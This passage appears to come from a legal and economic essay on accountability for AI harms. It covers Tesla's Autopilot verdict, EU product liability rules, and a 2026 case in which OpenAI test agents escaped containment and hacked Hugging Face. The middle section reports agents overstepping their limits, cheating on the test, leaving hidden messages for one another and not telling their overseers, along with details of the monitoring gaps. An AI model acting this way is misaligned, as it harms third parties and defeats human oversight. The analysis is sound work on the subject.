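The plaintiffs nearly had to argue their case without the most important record, the package of data a Tesla sends the company after a crash. Tesla can use this data to make a video of what the car detected and how its software responded. The plaintiffs asked for the data in 2023, but Tesla said that it had searched its servers and that the car had apparently never sent the package.

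In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the package and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla had had it "all along", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of trying to delete the data and of persuading a police investigator not to ask for them. They asked the judge to declare Tesla liable without a trial. Tesla called the failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a careless one. Bloom granted the plaintiffs' request only in part, and Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) says that she rejected the accusation of bad faith. The jury still heard about the data. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) reports that a Tesla engineer could not explain at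 the trial what had happened to them.

In October 2025, a different judge in a different lawsuit from *Benavides* found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded court orders to hand over information, as Electrek reported at the time. Some press coverage has confused the two cases, making Tesla's conduct in *Benavides* look worse. Even on Tesla's own account of *Benavides*, though, the company told the family it had no data when it had all of it, and the family found out otherwise because the police had kept the computer.

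### The verdict

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. The verdict was the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death involving Autopilot, according to the law firm WSHB. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Under Florida law, Tesla had to pay only its own share of the *compensatory damages*, which cover the victims' losses. It also had to pay *punitive damages*, which are added to punish and deter.

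| Award | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla could have paid much less. The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025), and Tesla refused.

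Compensatory and punitive damages require very different proof. To win compensation, the plaintiffs had to show that a defect contributed to the crash, but not that anyone at Tesla had behaved badly. To collect it, they also needed a defendant with enough money, because McGee's 67% share comes to about $86 million, more than almost any driver could pay. For punitive damages, they needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which the Florida courts compare to the recklessness required for manslaughter. Fortune (2025) reports that Bloom thought a jury could find that Tesla had acted with "reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit.

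Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. American product liability can compensate victims without anyone having a guilty mind, but most of the money in this case depends on the jury having found something close to one. The jury found it in the company, without convicting any employee. This fits List and Pettit's view that a company can be responsible in its own right. It also partly answers the punishability view, since the jury condemned Tesla as well as making it pay.

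### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments, as Insurance Journal reports. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending, in an entry last updated in July 2026.

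Tesla first argues that McGee alone caused the crash. It says that no car is foolproof and that a manufacturer should not have to insure the world against reckless drivers. It adds that its car met or exceeded industry standards. The plaintiffs argue that Tesla could foresee drivers like McGee and had a practical way to stop them. Bloom ruled before the trial that meeting industry standards is evidence, but not proof, that a product is sound. This is surely right, because otherwise an industry could protect itself by keeping its standards low.

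Tesla and its supporters also argue that the verdict will discourage innovation. They say a company may offer no new safety features if offering one makes it liable for not offering three more. That objection would be strong if the plaintiffs had complained about Tesla selling Autopilot at all. But their best arguments concerned its use on a road that Tesla's manual excluded, by a driver whose inattention Tesla's software had already detected. A company could avoid that liability by enforcing its own instructions.

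Tesla has a stronger case against the punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court barred the family of another driver who died while using Autopilot from seeking such damages, because Tesla had complied with industry standards and its features were "state-of-the-art". Federal judges have to follow Florida law in a case like this one. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly law centre, adds that the plaintiffs tried their whole case on strict liability, so the jury could have punished the company simply because it found a defect. The jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability that would rule this out. The plaintiffs can answer that Tesla was culpable, since the NTSB had recommended better safeguards in 2017 and Tesla's own system had repeatedly recorded McGee's misuse.

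If the appeals court keeps some punitive damages, it will still have to decide how much. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. That cap would be $387 million if based on the full $129 million, well above the award, but only about $128 million if based on Tesla's own share. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of its share, about $43 million.

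It also says that the award is almost 10,000 times the comparable federal penalty of $21,000 per vehicle. This comparison is misleading because federal penalties add up by vehicle, up to a legal limit, and every similar car Tesla sold had the same design.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the verdict against Tesla or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Florida's legislature might also help Tesla. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

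### Europe's new product rules

The European Union adopted common rules on defective products in 1985 and updated them in 2024 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version, Directive 2024/2853, into national law, and it will cover products that companies put on the market after that date. Its effects are easiest to see if we suppose that the driverless car killed the pedestrian in Europe.

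Her family would first need a product and someone to sue. The directive settles the American argument about software by listing it as a product, whether it comes inside a car or over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that substantially modifies a product after it leaves the original manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe, and sometimes the warehouse company that shipped the product. They are therefore much more likely to find a defendant within reach of their own courts.

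Next they would have to show a defect. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard is closer to the consumer-expectation test than to the risk-utility test, and it does not formally require proof of an alternative design. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and how it is affected by any ability to keep learning after release. The last factor applies directly to Matthias's lift. The lift's ability to learn is part of the product, so the manufacturer may be liable for what it learns.

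The family would probably need the company's data. Once they have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form they can understand, within limits that protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs can already demand such evidence, as those in *Benavides* did, but plaintiffs in many European countries have had much less power to do so.

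The family would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

A court must also presume that a known defect caused the harm if the harm is the kind such a defect typically causes. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

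The first presumption gives companies a good reason to search thoroughly for their data. If Tesla had failed to produce the crash package after a European court ordered it to, it would have had to prove that its car was not defective. The presumption about safety rules will be less useful for now, because it applies only when a company has broken a rule, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

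The company could then defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the car, but not if the defect came from software updates under its control or from its failure to supply a safety update. It could also argue that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is much harder than showing that its own engineers were careful, because a published paper describing the same problem could defeat this defence. Member states that excluded the defence under the old rules, such as Finland and Luxembourg, may continue to exclude it. Other states may exclude it only for specific kinds of product, and only if the exclusion is proportionate and in the public interest.

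These rules cover much of what philosophers call the responsibility gap. If every engineer took reasonable care but the fault was discoverable, the family gets compensation even if nobody deserves punishment. If nobody could have discovered the fault, the family may get nothing, at least in countries that keep the defence.

The directive would also have changed the damages in *Benavides*. Under it, a manufacturer's liability does not fall because someone else, such as a careless driver, helped cause the harm, so Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation and could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee. However, European courts award much less than $129 million for such injuries, and the directive provides only for compensation, not punitive damages.

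### Harms outside the directive

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and loss of data, unless the property or data is used only for work. It does not create a claim for financial loss alone, discrimination or invasion of privacy. It would therefore not help the customer whose vaccines spoiled in an unrefrigerated lorry, or a job applicant rejected by a program because of her sex. It would not have helped Scott Shambaugh either, because an attack on his reputation is not one of the listed harms, and the directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

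Advice from chatbots is a borderline case. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and hurt her foot. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product. A chatbot is software, but it is unclear whether a court would treat the same advice from one as a defect in the software or as information.

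In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for some of these cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people who sue under national rules that require proof of fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused what the AI system did. The job applicant could have used the directive, because national law allows claims for discrimination.

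The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the European Parliament split over whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. She said that if a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook.

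Kokalari's answer is more about preventing harm than compensating victims, since the AI Act gives them no right to damages. But van Sparrentak's comparison is a little out of date, because someone physically injured by a company's AI software will soon have much the same claim as the owner of a charger that explodes. A new law would most help people who lose a job, a loan or their privacy, and the withdrawn proposal would only have made it easier for them to prove fault.

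## When an AI agent does wrong and no human intended it

Product liability mostly concerns things that companies sell. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had never planned to release the main model involved, and nobody there had told it to attack Hugging Face. But during the attack, one of the agents noted that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized". If a person had written that during a break-in, it would count against them in court as evidence that they knew they might not be allowed in.

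### What the agents reached and when OpenAI knew

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that were stuck escaped their test environment, left messages for one another on an internal system and searched the internet for solutions. They broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might have some. Most of them already had the right answer but wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading program would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not raise their scores.

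Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later added that its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they could also have changed the company's private source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

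| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal system, and OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown AI agent, which it has reported to law enforcement |
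| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to connect its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI went public within about a day, which compares well with Cruise's conduct after its taxi dragged a pedestrian. OpenAI's first announcement did not mention what the team had seen in May, but its August account did.

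OpenAI also traced the breach to several of its own decisions. It had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had not turned on the monitoring it used on many of its training runs. Some tasks may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. Training had rewarded some elaborate cheating. The people who handled the July crash did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

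The first decision had a good reason, because OpenAI could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do it. But that reason does not justify the lack of monitoring, since OpenAI could have watched the agents without limiting what they did. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The version it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors with hindsight, but even mediocre monitoring would have been better than none.

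OpenAI has since required such monitoring when it tests its most capable models with access to software tools. It has therefore met most of the traceability view's requirements by identifying the decisions, explaining them and starting to correct them. No court or regulator has yet decided whether those decisions were acceptable.

### The guilty mind

Most serious crimes require a *guilty mind*, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Someone who walks off with a stranger's coat is a thief if she knows it belongs to someone else, but not if she mistakes it for her own. American criminal law commonly distinguishes four states of mind, from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

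The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires that the intruder intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences cover damage the intruder caused recklessly, or even by accident, but only if the intruder meant to get in. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, adds that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

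No human at OpenAI seems to fit this description. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under current law. Sokhansanj (2026) also argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would produce "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

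If hundreds of employees, rather than AI agents, had broken into Hugging Face to do better on a company test, prosecutors could probably have charged both the employees and OpenAI, under the 1909 rule that holds companies criminally liable for their employees' crimes. But the rule applies only if an employee has committed a crime, and an AI agent cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. The agents' apparent intentions therefore do not count in law, and the humans who could have been guilty did not intend the break-in.

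Prosecutors might try to combine what different people at OpenAI knew, as the appeals court allowed in the 1987 bank case. One team knew in May that agents had reached the internet, and others knew in July that hacking tests were starting again. Together, these facts suggest that OpenAI was running hacking tests on agents that could get out. This would be good evidence of recklessness, but knowing that agents might get out is very different from intending them to break into Hugging Face.

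The privacy lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that a company can plead ignorance the first time, but not after a second or third incident. This is persuasive about the general danger, but a company that knows its agents sometimes break into computers may still not know about a particular break-in. Repeated incidents are better evidence that the company ignored a risk than that it knowingly hacked anyone.

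### Civil claims that need no intent

Hugging Face could sue for negligence without showing that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack it. It would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused its losses. OpenAI's own research would help, because the company found that a model's tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. OpenAI could reply that those precautions would have spoiled the test, so Hugging Face would do better to focus on the lack of monitoring.

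The loss may be harder to prove than the carelessness. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when a victim has lost only money, and much of Hugging Face's loss was probably the time its staff spent on repairs.

*Strict liability* would remove the need to prove carelessness. Courts already apply it to people who keep wild animals and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. If a zoo's tiger escapes, the zoo must generally pay for any injuries the tiger causes, even if the cage was well built. Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

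Without a new law, Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that testing AI agents is like blasting. Courts ask, among other things, whether an activity remains highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. The 100-fold reduction would help OpenAI because it suggests that ordinary precautions can remove most of the danger. Stronger evidence that OpenAI was careless would therefore weaken Hugging Face's case for strict liability under the existing rule.

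Another option, suggested by Ohm, is for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to use its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices against AI companies. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended the harm.

This power is better suited to misleading safety promises than to the break-in, whose main victim was another company. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company disobeys.

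### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred companies facing these civil claims from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The section applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

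The section removes a defence but does not create a new right to sue. The plaintiff must still prove every part of a recognised claim, which in negligence means a duty, a failure to take reasonable care, and a loss caused by that failure. Defendants can still offer evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

If the firm whose agent booked an unrefrigerated lorry for vaccines is in California, it cannot defend itself by saying that the agent chose the lorry. But if the customer sues for negligence, the firm can say that it tested the agent on hundreds of refrigerated loads and had no reason to expect the mistake. In Matthias's terms, the California section rules out the excuse that nobody controlled the machine but largely leaves the excuse that nobody could have known what it would do.

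The California section helps even less when a claim requires knowledge or intent. Defendants there can no longer argue that the agent did it by itself, but they can still say that none of them knew, because the plaintiff has to prove that they did. The section doesn't help prosecutors, because it applies only to civil cases.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The first test came on 29 September 2026, when the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to.

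LASST therefore has to prove knowledge despite section 1714.46. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). *Willful blindness* usually means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The known facts do not fit this definition very well, because a message that never reached the right people in May looks more like poor organisation than a decision not to find out.

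LASST also argues that OpenAI's practices were unfair because OpenAI left others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. This is probably its better argument, since it does not require that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in.

The agents did not hack LASST, which is another difficulty for its lawsuit. LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing officials and the public about the breach. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the organisation was responding to a threat to its mission and not just preparing to sue.

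Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Negligence does not require malice, but Hugging Face may have other reasons not to sue. It is working with OpenAI on the investigation and has joined an OpenAI programme that gives defenders access to its models.

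LASST has asked the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. But if OpenAI did not knowingly cause the first break-in, it could repeat the same mistakes without clearly disobeying such an order. An order to monitor every test would be easier to enforce. OpenAI calls the lawsuit, which seeks no damages, "completely without merit". The case still appears to be pending, with no reported ruling on whether LASST can sue or whether OpenAI broke the law.

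California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate lawsuit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. He does not have to show a personal loss to sue. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, quotes Bonta's charge that the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight". "Knowingly" describes the decision to run the test, which OpenAI certainly made, and not the break-in. Philosophers reason the same way when they hold a driver with epilepsy responsible for deciding to drive.

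Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed his investigation. A coalition of state attorneys general had already demanded more openness (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If he is right, OpenAI gave a full account of the Hugging Face breach partly because Hugging Face had announced it first.

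Bonta is seeking an order to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, a defendant would owe only $200,000, so the order would probably matter more than the penalties. Smalley reports that OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. That is a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue, but it is a weak defence, because OpenAI could foresee a risk that every major developer has identified.

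### Reckless design and reckless deployment

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to Hawley, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Criminal penalties for hacking would clearly apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

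The split between developer and operator makes little difference for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. It would matter more for an agent like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Its operator let it publish whatever it wrote about strangers, which might count as reckless deployment. The companies behind its models could say that they had no control over how he used them. That defence would be weaker if their tests had shown that the models readily attacked people who criticised them. Both the operator and the companies could have been reckless, so a court should not have to choose between them.

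Recklessness is easier to prove than intent because no one has to have intended the particular break-in, but someone must still have been aware of the risk. By OpenAI's account, its leaders did not understand after the July crash that the agents' messages and internet access showed a wider failure of containment. If that is true, the decision to resume testing may have been careless without being reckless. The next company to make the same decision will find it much harder to claim that it was unaware of the risk.

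The bill would therefore leave some victims without compensation. At the hearing, Hawley spoke of agents that "crash a hospital ER". If an agent did this despite its developer's reasonable precautions, or because of ordinary carelessness, a rule about recklessness would not make anyone pay the patients, but Ohm's strict liability would. Ohm also considered state *tort law*, the law on civil wrongs such as negligence, "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. He saw a place for criminal law, but warned that the need to prove intent would sometimes limit it, because legislators wrote that requirement for humans.

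Resistance to Hawley comes largely from his own party. President Trump and other Republicans have urged restraint in regulating AI so that American companies can compete with China. Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst made the same point at the hearing, though Ernst also acknowledged fears about the technology. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed a White House document that committed them to safety values and described controls and audits that companies should adopt. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". That does not seem to amount to accountability, since the document gives people harmed by an agent no one to complain to and no remedy.

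The cost of lawsuits could slow American developers competing with China, but someone still has to pay for a break-in when the developer escapes liability. In this case it was Hugging Face, another American AI company, which had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. Competition with China is therefore a reason to keep the total cost of accidents and precautions low, but not a particular reason for the victim to bear it.

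The companies have been more cautious than the senators. OpenAI said it was working with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not endorse Hawley's plan. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

### Using the agent's conduct as evidence

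Even if Congress changes the law, courts will still have to work out what the humans knew and how careful they were. A 2026 proposal called *operational agency* would let courts use an AI system's conduct as evidence when judging the culpability of the people who designed, trained and deployed it. The system would not become a legal person or a defendant.

The Hugging Face breach left plenty of such evidence. The agents refused to give up, which points to training that rewarded success and seldom rewarded stopping. They also cheated on the test, and OpenAI found that similar cheating had increased during training. They spent days outside the test environment, which shows how little anyone was watching. A court could infer all this even if nobody at OpenAI had written an incriminating memo.

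The proposal is much weaker as a way of proving intent or knowledge. One agent noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised, which shows that the model could recognise the problem but not that any human had. Bot Mutiny reports that the research group METR found that the agents did not try to tell humans what was happening, which, if anything, helps to explain why the humans did not know. Treating the agents' aims as OpenAI's would mean convicting the company without proving the guilty mind that the offence requires.

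A single agent's behaviour can also mislead. Some agents read the messages about Hugging Face and declined to take part, with one calling the attack "clearly unethical". Others went ahead, although OpenAI had trained both groups, so a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each quote agents that helped their case. Running the same model many times, with and without a particular safeguard, would be more informative. OpenAI did this after the breach and found the 100-fold difference. Such an experiment provides excellent evidence of what a precaution would have achieved, though little evidence of what anyone intended.

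Operational agency would therefore be most useful in cases about negligence or defective design. It also depends on developers keeping the agents' written reasoning, which they may be less willing to do if it can make them lose a lawsuit. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of the AI safety group Apollo Research, recommended at the Senate hearing that developers preserve this reasoning.

### What each route requires

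The routes to a human or corporate defendant differ in how much they require anyone to have known or intended.

| Route | What the case must establish | Whom or what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking charge | Someone intended to enter a computer without permission | A guilty person, or a company that answers for one |
| California's hacking law, as LASST uses it | OpenAI knowingly caused the break-in | Guilty knowledge, though the remedy is only an order |
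| Hawley and Murphy's recklessness rule | A developer or user consciously ignored a serious risk | A culpable decision |
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care caused the loss | A traced decision |
| Unfair or deceptive practices | A business practice was harmful or misleading | A traced decision |
| Strict liability | The defendant's AI caused the loss | A defendant |

Only the first three routes require someone with a guilty mind, and of those only the federal charge requires that person to have intended the break-in. The punishability view is therefore right about hacking prosecutions but wrong about accountability in general, since a court can question OpenAI, judge its decisions and make it pay damages without finding anyone who deserves punishment. Strict liability requires even less than the traceability view, because Hugging Face would have to trace the intrusion to OpenAI but not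 to the missing monitoring or any other choice.

Someone must also be willing to use these routes. Hugging Face, which has the best claim for damages, has not sued. A campaigning organisation and an elected official filed the two known lawsuits over the breach. Hugging Face did report the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, but it is unclear what became of the report.

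## The incentives each arrangement gives a developer

OpenAI could have monitored its agents before they reached Hugging Face's servers. Whether a developer takes such a precaution depends partly on what it expects to lose without it, and each accountability arrangement changes that expected loss. Economists have analysed such decisions since the 1960s, mostly in the context of ordinary accidents.

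### Care and the amount of activity

In the standard model, which Shavell (2002) presents in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, a firm chooses a level of care, *x*, that costs it *c*(*x*). More care lowers *p*(*x*), the probability of an accident that would do harm *h*. The best level of care is the one that minimises

*c*(*x*) + *p*(*x*)*h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. Some accidents still happen, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do. Since *h* includes deaths and injuries, the answer is only as good as the figure a court puts on a life.

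The table uses Shavell's example of an accident that does harm of 100, in any unit of money.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total, all of which the firm bears under strict liability | Firm's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Under strict liability, the firm pays for its care and for all the harm, so it chooses moderate care, which has the lowest total cost. Under negligence, it pays for the harm only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires moderate care, the firm can spend 3 and owe nothing. Spending less would leave it with expected damages of 15, and spending more would bring no benefit. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand wrote the negligence standard as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if the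 burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size.

Strict liability and negligence therefore lead firms to take the same care. But Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that only strict liability restrains how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes. Careful taxi drivers still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence, they owe nothing for those accidents, so fares don't cover the harm and people take too many taxis.

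Suppose a driverless-taxi company can serve up to four towns. Serving each town requires moderate care, which costs 3 and still leaves an expected harm of 10. The benefits below come from another of Shavell's examples.

| Towns served | Total benefit | Benefit minus care (the company's gain under negligence) | Benefit minus care and harm (its gain under strict liability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 37 | 27 |
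| 2 | 60 | 54 | 34 |
| 3 | 69 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 71 | 59 | 19 |

The third town adds a benefit of 9 but costs 3 in care and causes 10 in harm, so the company should stop at two. Under negligence it expands to three, because people in the third town bear the harm. For a developer of AI agents, the number of agents it runs corresponds to the number of towns. If each agent has a small risk of causing harm that careful monitoring cannot remove, a developer liable only for negligence has no financial reason to consider that risk when deciding whether to run ten times as many.

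A court could in principle find someone negligent for doing an activity at all, such as driving down an icy mountain road for little reason. Courts rarely do this because they would have to judge what the activity was worth to the defendant. That is hard to judge for a drive and much harder for the release of a general-purpose AI model.

American courts usually reserve strict liability for dangerous activities that are also uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) objects to the requirement that the activity be uncommon. This requirement is a particular problem for AI, because strict liability could stop applying to a dangerous kind of agent once it became widely used, when the total harm would be greatest.

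Negligence also does not cover precautions that a court cannot observe. In Shavell's example, nobody knows how often a driver usually checks the mirror. A car manufacturer makes thousands of choices about safety, and Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, doubts that courts could say whether sensors should detect black ice or how long to test a new material. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only what harm the car did, and the manufacturer has a reason to consider every choice.

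### One fix under several arrangements

We have assumed so far that the firm always pays what it owes. In practice it may not, because victims may not know who harmed them, may lack proof or may find a lawsuit too expensive.

Suppose a fix for the driverless car costs the company $3 million a year and prevents one crash a year that would do $5 million of harm. The fix is worth making. But if the company has to pay for such crashes only 40% of the time, the fix saves it only $2 million a year in damages, so the company is better off skipping the fix.

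| Arrangement | Chance the company pays | Amount it pays | What the fix saves it | Does it make the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages, poor records | 40% | $5 million | $2 million | No |
| Ordinary damages, better records | 70% | $5 million | $3.5 million | Yes |
| Multiplied damages, poor records | 40% | $12.5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Perfect records, no sanction | – | $0 | $0 | No |

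The expected saving from the fix is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount. Better records raise the chance because more victims can prove what happened, and heavier sanctions raise the amount. Supporters of the traceability view focus on the chance and supporters of the punishability view on the amount, but the saving is zero if either is zero. With ordinary damages, the fix is worthwhile for this company only if the chance of having to pay them is at least 60%.

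The example also shows why a company may not keep good records voluntarily. With poor records, it skips the fix and expects to pay $2 million a year in damages. With better records, it makes the fix and spends $3 million. Even if keeping them is free, better records leave the company $1 million a year worse off, although society as a whole gains $2 million. This is a good argument for making such records compulsory.

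The row with no sanction slightly understates a developer's incentive to make cars safe, because a company can lose customers as well as lawsuits. If passengers could see how safe each company's cars were, the safer company could charge more. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, a restaurant gains nothing by being cleaner than the rest if diners know only the average risk. Published crash records could therefore encourage some safety improvements even without a sanction, provided that they let customers compare companies. They would do much less to protect pedestrians, who don't choose which company's cars they encounter.

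Multiplied damages work like the larger fine needed to deter the trading agent that manipulates a market. Dividing the ordinary $5 million award by the 40% chance of paying gives $12.5 million, so the company again expects to pay $5 million a year if it does nothing.

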